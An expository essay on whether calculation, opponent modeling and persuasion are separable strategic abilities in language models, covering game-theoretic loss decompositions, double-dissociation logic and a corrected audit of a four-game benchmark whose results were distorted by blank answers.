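# Calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion as separable parts of strategic skill

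## What it takes to do well against other agents

Strategic skill is the ability to get good results when the outcome depends on other agents' choices as well as one's own. People need it to bid at an auction, haggle over a price, play poker or agree with a colleague on who will do which half of a job. Economists have had a mathematical theory of such situations, game theory, since the 1940s. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, especially language models, which are the programs behind chatbots. These models learn to continue a text by training on large amounts of text, and people increasingly use them to negotiate and make decisions on their behalf.

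An agent can do well against others through calculation, opponent modeling or persuasion. Calculation is working out which action leads to the best outcome, given the rules and a view of what the others will do. Opponent modeling is inferring another player's beliefs, aims or habits and using them to anticipate that player, who may also be a partner. Persuasion is changing what others believe, want or do by telling them things. A negotiator who gets a good price may have calculated better, sensed that the seller was in a hurry, or persuaded the seller to accept less, and nobody can tell which from the price alone. It is an open question whether these are separate abilities in a language model or a single one, and stating that question precisely takes a little game theory.

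### Games, beliefs and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces the subject with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges: a safe one, one under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one full of cobras. If the traveller is alone, only the odds matter. After watching for some days, the traveller might estimate the risk at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras, and studying these risks doesn't change them. The problem is different if the traveller is a fugitive and a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank. The pursuer will expect the fugitive at the safe bridge, which makes it dangerous, but the pursuer can also anticipate that the fugitive will realise this, and so on without end.

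In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome, usually points in experiments with language models. Chess players can see everything that has happened so far, but in many other games they can't. Rock-paper-scissors players can't see each other's simultaneous choices, and poker players can't see the cards in each other's hands. Such cards are private information, which game theorists call a player's "type", as in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012).

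In game theory, a belief is a set of probabilities over whatever a player cannot see, such as a 30% chance that the opponent holds a king. It is the information a player needs to choose well, and an experimenter can check it against the truth. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) point out in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. A belief about the other player's next move is more plainly called a forecast.

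A best response to a forecast of the other player's move is an action with the highest expected payoff, and several actions can tie. An action's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each possible move, each weighted by the probability of that move. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action at random with probability one third. This strategy is safe because it earns zero on average against anyone, but it earns no more against a very bad player, and it is a best response only to an opponent who plays the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), common belief in everyone's rationality is not enough to guarantee equilibrium play, which involves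 correct beliefs about what the others will choose.

### How a language model plays through text

A language model takes in and produces text, so someone has to turn the game into words and the words back into moves. Sobotka and colleagues print their whole prompt for a repeated game with two actions, A and B. The prompt begins with a statement that the model is playing repeatedly against one other player, that both choose at the same time, and that everybody wants points. It then gives one sentence for each of the four possible outcomes, the history with one line per round, and a request to reply with only the letter of the next action. A program reads the letter, looks up the points, adds a line to the history and sends the longer prompt for the next round.

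The four outcomes in the printed example are these, with the model's points first:

| | Other player: A | Other player: B |
|---|---|---|
| Model: A | 4.2, 6.5 | 4.4, 8.9 |
| Model: B | 9.6, 3.8 | 7.9, 5.3 |

B gives the model more points than A whichever column the other player picks, and B is likewise better for the other player in either row, so both playing B is the only equilibrium. A model facing this table can therefore choose correctly by comparing its own payoffs, without predicting what its opponent will do, although in the sample history the model chose A in rounds 2 and 8. Sobotka and colleagues drew their payoff tables at random, and for many such tables the right action depends on the opponent. Two tables in the same format can thus require different abilities, and a single average over games can hide that difference.

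The code around the model is part of the player. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness; it builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state of play. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for the model together with its prompts, the parser that extracts its moves and the software that runs it. A fault in the harness can distort what a study reports about the model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had to correct their first release because they had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some models hit the cap and returned nothing, and the parser silently filled in a fixed move. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded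 moves were artifacts of this kind. The first release's strategic profile of the model Kimi K2 was invalid as a result.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to reason from them, theory of mind. In their best-known test of it, a child is told that Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and that Anne moves the marble to a box while Sally is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Psychologists treat the right answer, the basket, as a sign of theory of mind. A child who says "the box" is reporting where the marble is, and has not separated Sally's belief from their own knowledge.

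The false-belief test goes back to a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Children heard a story in which a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is away, and they were asked where Maxi would look for it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine.

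To test a large language model, the experimenter types in the story and asks the same question. Small models often have trouble with the question format, so researchers compare the probabilities these models assign to the alternative endings. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that one correct answer is weak evidence, because the Maxi story and its correct answer are widely available on the internet and probably in most training data. Small changes to such stories have also made models perform much worse. For example, if the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, and the familiar answer becomes wrong. Researchers have since written new stories to keep models from relying on memorized answers.

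Even when the story is new, the model only answers a question about Sally. It has nothing to gain from her and no move to make. In a game, the model must also choose its own moves, and it may describe another agent correctly without choosing well against that agent. Researchers call the first skill literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind.

### One opponent, three abilities

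Suppose a player's opponent in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% of the time each. The winner of each round gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores zero.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, compared with 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for rock and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for scissors. Working out from the opponent's frequencies that paper is the best choice is calculation, though a very simple case of it. Estimating those frequencies, from earlier rounds or from other knowledge of the opponent, is opponent modeling.

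A player who forecasts the opponent exactly but then picks at random earns 0, the same as a player who picks at random without a forecast. Another player who always plays paper out of habit earns the full 0.4 without knowing anything about the opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) conclude in *Beyond Successful Play* that a language model's payoff in live play does not establish that the model has inferred what its opponent believes. They break a decision into a chain from the history of play to a forecast, a best response to that forecast, the action taken and the payoff, and they check each link separately.

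Persuasion changes the opponent's probabilities, which here start at 60% rock and 20% each for paper and scissors. Suppose the player announces before the round that they will play scissors. If the opponent half believes this and shifts to 80% rock and 10% each for the other two, the expected score from playing paper rises from 0.4 to 0.7 a round. The announcement in this example is a lie, but persuasion can also be honest. Two people who want to meet and have not agreed on a place do best if one of them names a place and then goes there.

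### Where the lost points go

Write q for how the opponent really behaves, q′ for the player's forecast and a for the action the player takes. Let u(a, q) be the expected payoff of action a against behavior q, and BR(q) the best response to q. The most the player could have earned is u(BR(q), q). What the player lost, compared with that, splits into two parts:

u(BR(q), q) − u(a, q) = [u(BR(q), q) − u(BR(q′), q)] + [u(BR(q′), q) − u(a, q)]

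The first bracket is the forecast cost: what a player would lose by responding perfectly to the forecast, given that the forecast may be wrong. The second is the response cost, the further loss from doing something other than the best response to one's own forecast. The identity holds for any numbers, since the middle term appears once with each sign. In the rock-paper-scissors example it gives the following, with forecasts in the order rock, paper, scissors:

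| Forecast | Action | Earns | Forecast cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | paper | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 30 | paper | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 20, 20 | random | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20, 60, 20 | scissors | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20, 60, 20 | random | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 20, 60, 20 | paper | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The forecast loss can never be negative, because no move earns more than the best response to the opponent's actual play. The response loss is negative when a poor response happens to make up for a wrong forecast. In the last row, the player wrongly expects paper and should therefore choose scissors, but plays paper instead. The two mistakes cancel out, and the player earns as much as one who made neither. A total loss of zero therefore doesn't prove that the player did either step well.

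The forecast of 40, 30, 30 is wrong by a fair margin, but the error doesn't lower the payoff because paper is still the best choice. A forecast affects the payoff only through the action it leads to, and the game determines how wrong it can be before that action changes. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports an example from repeated games in which each player either cooperates or defects. Against an opponent that moved at random, the tested model identified the opponent's type with an accuracy of only 0.26, yet put a probability of 0.87 on the optimal action. Constant defection is the best response to a random opponent and also the safe choice for a player who doesn't know its opponent's type.

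Older language models provide an example of the opposite pattern. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played the same action. Llama-2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves correctly, but its play fell short of the best possible by 0.857 points a round, not much better than the shortfall of 1 expected from random play. Playing the best response to the model's own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.119. By the accounting above, about 0.12 of the shortfall came from the model's forecasts and about 0.74 from its responses to them. The same method can be applied to newer models, though their losses may divide quite differently.

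The two costs do not necessarily measure two separate abilities. Kingston and colleagues treat the accuracy of a belief and the consistency of the action with it as separate quantities, since a player can act against a correct belief or act consistently on a wrong one. They ask the model for its belief in a separate exchange from the one in which it moves, so they point out that a model whose action does not fit its reported belief may be ignoring that belief or following another one that it did not report. A miscalculation could produce the same mismatch. The response cost does not set an upper limit on any of these errors, because they can cancel out, and an average over many rounds can hide this.

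In longer games such as poker, the payoff of a bet depends on how both players continue, so calculating it requires values for positions in the middle of the hand. Kingston and colleagues assign these values by assuming that play continues according to a computed near-equilibrium. An opponent who learns will also change q in response to what the player does. The split then applies to one decision at a time, with the history up to that point held fixed.

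Persuasion changes q, which both brackets take as given, so neither bracket captures it. If q₀ is the opponent's behavior without the message and q₁ is their behavior after hearing it, the gain for someone who responds perfectly in both cases is u(BR(q₁), q₁) − u(BR(q₀), q₀). For the false announcement of scissors, that is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 points a round. A silent player with perfect forecasts and perfect responses shows no loss under this accounting but still earns 0.3 points a round less than the talker. Experiments that forbid players to talk cannot detect this difference. Persuasion may still draw on the other abilities, since an opponent who sees through the announcement will expect paper and play scissors, and a good liar would want to foresee that.

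### One ability, several, or a skill for every game

On one view, a single general ability, something like reasoning, accounts for all strategic skill. The tasks do depend on one another. Predicting a strong chess player requires finding strong moves for that player, and choosing words well requires forecasting the reply. In the hardest identification task of Sobotka and colleagues, the model can tell two opponents apart only by first working out the equilibrium of two different payoff tables, so opponent modeling there requires calculation. Van Duijn and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed other models on EgoSocialArena, a 2024 benchmark of social intelligence, mainly because of its logical and mathematical reasoning. If this view is right, models should rank in much the same order on every strategic task. Statistical analyses that look for one general factor in benchmark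 scores try to show this.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun argue that a single theory-of-mind score mixes distinct capabilities, and they built four games to measure them separately: one each for judging what a partner knows, bluffing and catching bluffs, converging on a shared word, and building trust. They assume that these capabilities are separate. Their data do not confirm it, because too few valid answers remained to show how the four measures relate to one another.

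Neither picture may be right, because the skills may belong to particular games, roles or even wordings. A model would then have learned habits that work in a particular game against a particular kind of opponent, and "calculation" would be a loose label for a collection of those habits. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a hide-and-seek game in which the seeker scores by matching the other player's choice and the hider by avoiding it. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training, the trained model won 1.9 points per 50-round match as seeker and lost 14.7 as hider. Both roles use the same two actions with the payoffs reversed, so a general skill at forecasting or responding should have carried over, although GPT-5.4 may just be a better seeker than hider. Wording can matter as much as role. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded their bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's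 bluffing rate rose from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

Mixed positions are also possible. Calculation might be general while persuasion is separate, or the answer might change from one generation of models to the next. The answer affects how far anyone can generalize from a test. If one ability underlies all these skills, a model's poker results are a fair guide to how well it would persuade a customer to buy something, and a set of false-belief stories might be nearly as informative a test as either. If the abilities are separate, a developer who has measured only game play knows little about persuasion, and a model that loses at every card game could still be very good at changing people's minds. If skills are tied to particular games, even two tests of the same ability might not agree, so a company that wants to know how a model will negotiate its supply contracts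 would have to watch it do so.

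## What would show that two abilities are separate

An engineer who builds a bargaining program can write one piece of code to forecast the other side's offers and another to work out the best reply. The two abilities are separate in the sense that the engineer can replace either piece on its own. A language model is a single network, but its abilities could be separate in three other senses. First, skill at calculation might not predict skill at persuasion across many models. Second, a model might use different internal mechanisms for the two, which researchers look for with probes (simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity). Third, training might be able to raise or lower one ability without changing the other.

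None of these kinds of separateness guarantees another. Scores on two abilities can rise and fall together even when separate mechanisms produce them. Arms and legs are different limbs, but tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, and larger language models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. The engineer's two pieces of code may also improve together from product to product, if the companies that can afford a good forecaster also pay for a good planner. Scores can also diverge when the abilities share a mechanism. If two developers start from the same network, and one trains it on poker while the other trains it on haggling, each model will probably do better at its own game, though both may still read opponents in the same way. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes a similar distinction for brains, where two mental processes may run on the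 same neural hardware.

Training one ability and checking whether others change is no more reliable a test. Ordinary training adjusts weights throughout a network, so training a model to bluff may disturb its arithmetic even if the two use different mechanisms. A developer may also raise a negotiation score by training in one habit, such as always opening with a low offer, which hardly counts as an ability. Even in the engineer's program, retraining the forecaster changes how much the planner earns, because the planner acts on the forecasts.

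Correlations between scores matter to a company that uses other tests to predict how a model will negotiate. A developer who wants a model that plans well but can't manipulate its users needs abilities that training can change one at a time. Training might still be able to do this even if scores are highly correlated across existing models.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, have long had to infer separate abilities from test scores. When a patient does badly on one task and normally on another, they call it a dissociation. A single dissociation does not by itself show that the tasks use separate abilities. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts an example that Karl Lashley published in 1930. Rats that had lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part of it, had serious trouble with a complex maze, but rats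 that had lost as much as half kept the habit of running a simpler one. The rats need not have separate abilities for complex and simple mazes, because the complex maze just takes more of whatever the injury removed.

In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) lists such differences in what tasks demand among the artifacts that can mislead researchers. He recommends relying on cases where the patient still performs one task normally, or at least far better than the other. That advice is hard to apply to language models because they have no healthy level for comparison.

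In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that showing two abilities are separate requires a second patient. If a patient with an injury to the temporal lobes has trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, sight may simply be easier to damage. A second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who has trouble with touch but not with sight rules out that explanation. Teuber called the pair of findings a double dissociation.

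The same reasoning applies to models as to patients. If model A scores 90 on a calculation test and 40 on a persuasion test, while model B scores 60 and 15, one general ability can explain all four scores, provided that A has more of it and the persuasion test is harder. The gap between A's two scores is not evidence that the abilities are separate, because 40 on a hard test may be a better performance than 90 on an easy one.

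If model B instead scores 50 on calculation and 70 on persuasion, a single general ability that raises both scores cannot explain the results. Model A would need more of that ability than B to score higher on calculation, but less of it to score lower on persuasion.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, write the two scores as t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p), where p is the level of a single underlying process. A crossover rules out such a process only if g₁ and g₂ both rise with p, or both fall. If one rises and the other falls, a single process routinely produces crossovers. Strategic tests can easily violate this condition. Suppose one model deliberates longer than another, which helps it on the calculation test, but the persuasion test cuts off long answers. The longer deliberation then raises its calculation score and lowers its persuasion score, so the two models cross over even though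 they differ only in how long they deliberate.

A third model can show that a single process doesn't explain both sets of scores. Suppose model C scores 95 on calculation and 80 on persuasion. From lowest to highest calculation score, the models are B (50), A (90) and C (95), and their persuasion scores are 70, 40 and 80, which fall and then rise. If a single process always raised or always lowered the scores on each test, the persuasion scores would only rise or only fall across that order. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for this reversal, which they call a reversed association, because a single process can produce both single and double dissociations.

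A reversed association shows that at least two processes are at work, but it doesn't show that either can change without the other. Kadlec and van Rooij prove this with an example. Let one score be the sum of two processes, p and r, and let r always equal −p². The score is then p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. Paired with a second score that always rises with p, this produces a reversed association, even though p completely determines r. Something similar could happen in a language model if all training that improved its calculation also made its messages blunter. The scores would show that there were two processes, but the developer still couldn't change one without changing the other.

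Evidence that two abilities are separate requires at least two measures. Henson shows that with only one, such as a player's winnings, even a crossover between two experimental conditions is compatible with a single process. For example, a longer record of past rounds might raise a model's winnings against one opponent and lower them against another. A single process could produce this result if its output rose over part of the range of its input and fell over another. Studies that report only who won are therefore poor evidence on separability, however many conditions they compare.

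### Noise, mixed tests and networks without modules

Test scores depend partly on luck. A model that would get 60% of all possible questions right will usually score between 50 and 70 on a test of 100 questions. Someone with fifty equally able models can compare 1,225 pairs, and will find some in which each model beats the other on one test by a sizable margin. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, built a neural network with a single mechanism and got apparent double dissociations from it. They argue that these were the tails of the bell curve that describes the network's performance. To guard against this, researchers can choose the pair of models first and then test both again on new questions. The 40-point and 30-point gaps between A and B would easily hold up on new tests of 100 questions, but on a test of ten questions a 30-point gap is only three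 answers and could be luck.

A real crossover may still have little to do with the abilities the tests are named after. A persuasion test also measures how well a model writes, and a calculation test written in prose also measures how well it reads. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes how comparing whole tasks misled researchers about sleep deprivation. Tired people do worse on a wide range of tasks, so one review concluded that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Experiments that separated the processes within a single task found that lack of sleep affected how people identified what they saw, but apparently not how they chose a response. Perhaps every task that researchers can score involves some perception, in which case no comparison of tasks could have revealed that the effect was narrower.

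The most discussed objection comes from artificial neural networks. Many neuropsychologists took a double dissociation as a sign of modules, components that each do a particular job and can fail alone. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. Concrete words, such as names of objects, had more features of meaning than abstract ones, and the network came to rely more on one set of connections for concrete words and on another for abstract words. Damage to one set mostly harmed the reading of abstract words, and damage to the other mostly harmed concrete words. By the usual reasoning, this would show a module for each kind of word, but both kinds used both sets of connections, to different degrees. Sternberg notes a counterargument, that networks without modules produce double dissociations only when they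 are fairly small. Today's language models are much larger than any of the networks in that dispute, but they are also far more complicated, so it is hard to say whether the counterargument applies to them.

Chater concludes from such cases that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover the structure of a mind, and that each finding needs judging on its merits. Davies largely agrees about the logic but thinks the critics have attacked a rule that few neuropsychologists ever followed. On his account, researchers infer separate modules because these are the best available explanation of the scores, and they should drop that inference when a better explanation appears. This seems right for language models too. A crossover between two models is a reason to take separate abilities seriously, and how good a reason depends on whether anyone has ruled out more mundane explanations.

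### Changing one ability at a time

Sternberg prefers to look for the parts of a single process. He calls two parts modules if each can be changed without changing the other. Showing this takes two manipulations, F and G, and two measures, M₁ and M₂, with four results: F changes M₁, F leaves M₂ alone, G changes M₂, and G leaves M₁ alone.

An experimenter can use repeated rock-paper-scissors to test whether a model's opponent modeling and calculation are separate. The opponent is a program that plays rock 60% of the time, whatever the model does. Each round, the experimenter asks the model to forecast the opponent's move and then choose its own. In one condition, the experimenter hides most of the earlier rounds from the model. In another, the experimenter replaces the simple payoffs with numbers that take long multiplication to compare. If the two abilities are separate, hiding the rounds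 should make the model's forecasts worse, but it should still choose moves that suit those forecasts as well as before. With the harder payoffs, it should forecast as well as before but choose worse moves given its forecasts.

All four results are necessary. If the experimenter only learned that hiding rounds makes forecasts worse but does not change responses, the measure of responses might be too crude to detect a change. The effect of the awkward payoffs on responses shows that the measure can detect one. Without a check that the awkward payoffs do not change forecasts, there would be no evidence that responses can change without forecasts changing too. If the payoffs also made forecasts worse, calculation might feed into opponent modeling but not the other way round, which Sternberg calls partial modularity.

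Good measures are harder to find than manipulations. Ideally, each measure would reflect only one ability. The response cost calculated earlier doesn't quite do this because it values actions by what the opponent actually does, which is why the player who wrongly expected paper and then played paper had a response cost of −0.8. If actions are valued by the player's own forecast instead, scissors is worth 0.4 and paper 0, so playing paper loses 0.4. This loss can never be negative, and a wrong forecast doesn't distort it in the same way.

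Two of the four results are also claims that nothing changed, and a small or noisy experiment will usually find no change even when there is one. Sternberg therefore wants researchers to report how large a change they could have detected. If an experiment would have missed a ten-point drop in a model's calculation, then finding that new training improved its bluffing and had "no significant effect" on its calculation is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

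Success would show that the two processes are functionally distinct in that model and that game. It wouldn't show where they are in the network or that they vary independently across models. If F and G are two kinds of training, the same four results show directly that training can change the abilities one at a time.

### Language models as test subjects

Language models are in some ways easier to study than patients. Davies explains that neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy minds share the same basic architecture, so that they can treat two patients as differently damaged versions of one system. With a language model, an experimenter can guarantee a shared architecture by running thousands of exact copies, and can then give each copy a different manipulation. Experimenters can't safely assume that models from different companies, such as Google and Anthropic, share an architecture.

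Comparisons across models provide weaker evidence. There are few models to compare, and many were built by the same company or trained on much the same internet text, so ten models may amount to far fewer independent observations. Results also depend on the wording and format of the prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite research by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes of format, such as different separators or a new order of instructions, changed accuracy by more than 76 points. A crossover between two models that appears under one wording may therefore vanish under another. The software that runs the test can also produce an entire false profile of abilities by itself.

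### The audit of the four-game framework

Pechon-Elkins and Chun titled the first release of their four-game study *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. They based their later correction on an audit of the models' raw answers.

Text-Dixit tests whether a model can judge what a partner knows. One player sees which of six surreal scenes is the target, gives a clue of two to four words, and predicts how confident the other player will be in guessing the scene. In Strategic Claim, a bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number, and chooses the lowest claim by the other player that it will challenge. A repeated prisoner's dilemma tests trust. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, and they may send messages before each round. In Say the Same Thing, two players start from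 different words and try to arrive at the same one. A sealed-bid auction serves as a control because it should require no insight into the other player.

The seven models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each played against every other model and against itself, for a total of 1,855 games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used the results to give each model a separate rating for each ability, using the Elo system that ranks chess players.

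The first release reported evidence that would suggest separate abilities. Kimi K2 had the highest ratings for judging a partner's knowledge (1681) and for trust (1886), but the lowest for bluffing (1187). Claude Haiku had the highest rating for bluffing (1687) and the lowest for judging a partner's knowledge (1333). Across the seven models, the correlation between bluffing and judging a partner's knowledge was −0.95, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun interpreted as a trade-off between empathic and adversarial reasoning. The correlation stayed strong when they left out any one model.

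Much of this came from blank answers caused by the 1,024-token cap, mostly in models that reason at length before answering. In Strategic Claim, the software replaced each blank with a claim of 1, which is the lowest number and never a bluff. These replacements made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced blanks with betrayals, which made up 78% of Kimi K2's moves. Because the other six models mostly cooperated, these betrayals let Kimi K2 beat them all and earn the top rating for "trust." In the auction, the software filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that never answered appeared to bid perfectly.

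These errors were worse than ordinary noise because they fell mainly on one kind of model, and so looked like a consistent trait of that kind. Leaving out one model at a time couldn't expose them, because more than one model had returned blanks and the ratings of all the others depended partly on games against those models.

The benchmark for bluffing was also wrong. According to the first release, a player in equilibrium who holds a 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34.0% of the time, and the models ended up within 4% of that rate. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived the figure from payoffs that the software didn't use. In the game the models played, a player gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If p is the probability that a claim is a bluff, a challenge is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero when p is one third. In equilibrium, players who hold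 a 1 or a 2 always bluff and spread their claims evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6, while everyone else tells the truth. One third of the claims of each of those numbers are then bluffs, so the opponent neither gains nor loses on average by challenging. Players who hold a 1, 2 or 3 therefore bluff two thirds of the time in equilibrium.

The close match in the first release was a coincidence produced by several mistakes. In the last two rounds, the bluffing rate was 51.5% among answers the models actually gave. Including the filled-in claims of 1 lowered the rate to 34.4%, close to the mistaken target.

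With the blanks removed, few models remain for any comparison between abilities:

| Abilities compared | Correlation in first release | Recalculated, all recorded moves | Valid answers only | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a partner and bluffing | −0.95 | −0.81 | −0.36 | 4 |
| Bluffing and trust | −0.82 | −0.82 | +0.04 | 5 |
| Judging a partner and trust | +0.72 | +0.39 | +0.89 | 5 |

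The 95% interval for the first correlation on valid answers runs from −0.96 to +0.85, which rules out almost nothing. Even a perfect correlation among four models would prove little. Two lists of four ratings can be matched up in 24 ways, and two of these give a perfect ranking, one in the same order and one reversed. The probability of a match that good by chance is therefore at least 2/24, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The +0.89 in the last row is also not significant in a test of the same kind after Pechon-Elkins and Chun correct for the number of comparisons. They withdrew the claim of a trade-off and concluded that they could not answer the question in either direction from their data.

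The remaining checks failed too. The auction was supposed to show that the games measured more than general strategic competence, but its correlations with them, originally near zero, couldn't be reproduced. Say the Same Thing gave all seven models identical ratings because both players always receive the same score, which makes every game a draw. The first release had wrongly concluded that the game was too easy. Claude Haiku bluffed at almost the same rate when the game came in plainer wording, but the first release reported that it stopped entirely. The analysis code had looked for a record that the reworded games didn't contain, and had reported the missing data as a bluffing rate of zero.

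Among the models that did answer, the rate of bluffing with a low number ranged from 10.9% for GPT-4o-mini to 73.2% for Claude Haiku. This difference is robust, but it may be one of temperament. Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas equilibrium play is to always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. For every model with reliable data, a single fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic formulas Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried.

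The first release took its title from one of those formulas. In that formula, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(λU), where U is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how closely the player follows payoffs. A λ of zero means random play, and a very large λ means nearly always choosing the best response. The first release compared the models' λ values with human values of 1.0 to 2.5. The correction drops that comparison because λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so doubling every payoff halves λ. Language models also have a temperature setting that makes their choices more or less random, and the data can't separate its effect from λ's.

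The games also cannot show whether a model adapted because it understood its opponent or because it followed a simple adjustment rule. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say researchers would need scripted partners to find out, so that the experimenter can change the partner's behavior and watch what the model does.

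## Calculation: working out the best move

Calculation starts from the rules of a game and a view of what the other players will do, and that view doesn't have to be accurate. A bidder who has been misinformed about a rival's budget has still calculated correctly if they pick the best bid against the budget they were told about.

The forms of calculation differ in where the player's view of the other players comes from. In look-ahead, the player assumes that the opponent will always find the strongest reply. To compute an equilibrium, the player starts with no view of the others and works out everybody's strategy at once from the payoffs. Only computing a best response uses information about the particular opponent, in the form of a forecast, such as "rock 60% of the time", that the player must get from another source.

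### Looking ahead through a tree

Suppose two players take turns and whatever one gains the other loses. The player goes left or right, the opponent replies with a or b, and the player then makes a last move. These are the scores the player can reach:

| Player's move | Opponent's reply | Scores open to the player | Player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| Left | b | 5 or 0 | 5 |
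| Right | a | 9 or 4 | 9 |
| Right | b | 1 or −2 | 1 |

The minimax method works backwards from the end. On the last move the player takes the larger number, so the four lines are worth 3, 5, 9 and 1. The opponent wants the player's score to be low, so they would answer left with a, which gives the player 3, and right with b, which gives 1. The player should therefore go left.

Against a weak opponent, that can be a mistake. If a beginner plays *a* 70% of the time whatever the player does, going right earns 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 on average, and going left earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. Right is better whenever the chance of *a* is above 40%. Only the assumption about the opponent has changed, not the tree.

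Working backwards doesn't help when both players choose at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors every fixed choice loses to another one, so a player has to find the probability with which to play each action. Regret matching is a common way to do this. A program plays against a copy of itself. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the one it took. In the next round it plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Suppose it starts with scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have been 1 point better and paper 2 points better, so it now plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. The probabilities keep changing, but their average over many rounds approaches one third each. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages approach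 an equilibrium.

### Strong moves without visible search

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁴, or 810,000, ways the next four moves (two by each player) can go. Chess programs therefore stop partway through each line and estimate who is winning. The best ones use neural networks for this, which raises the question of how well such a network plays without search.

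*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to predict the judgments of the chess engine Stockfish 16. The engine estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and the networks learned to predict those estimates from the position. The program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, of which only 1.33% began from a position in the training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from 2023, solved 66.5%.

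Search still makes a network stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the move-choosing network of the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when it searched 400 simulated continuations per move. With a rating gap that large, the stronger side should take about 96% of the points.

A chess network may look ahead internally even when it runs without a search algorithm. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's move-choosing network, which has a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. They ran it on a puzzle, replaced the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured the effect on the correct move's probability. The square where the player's following move would land, two turns into the future, had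 an unusually large effect. Replacing its values in a late layer cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13% on average. Replacing those of the most important square with no special role in the puzzle would have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also read the future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

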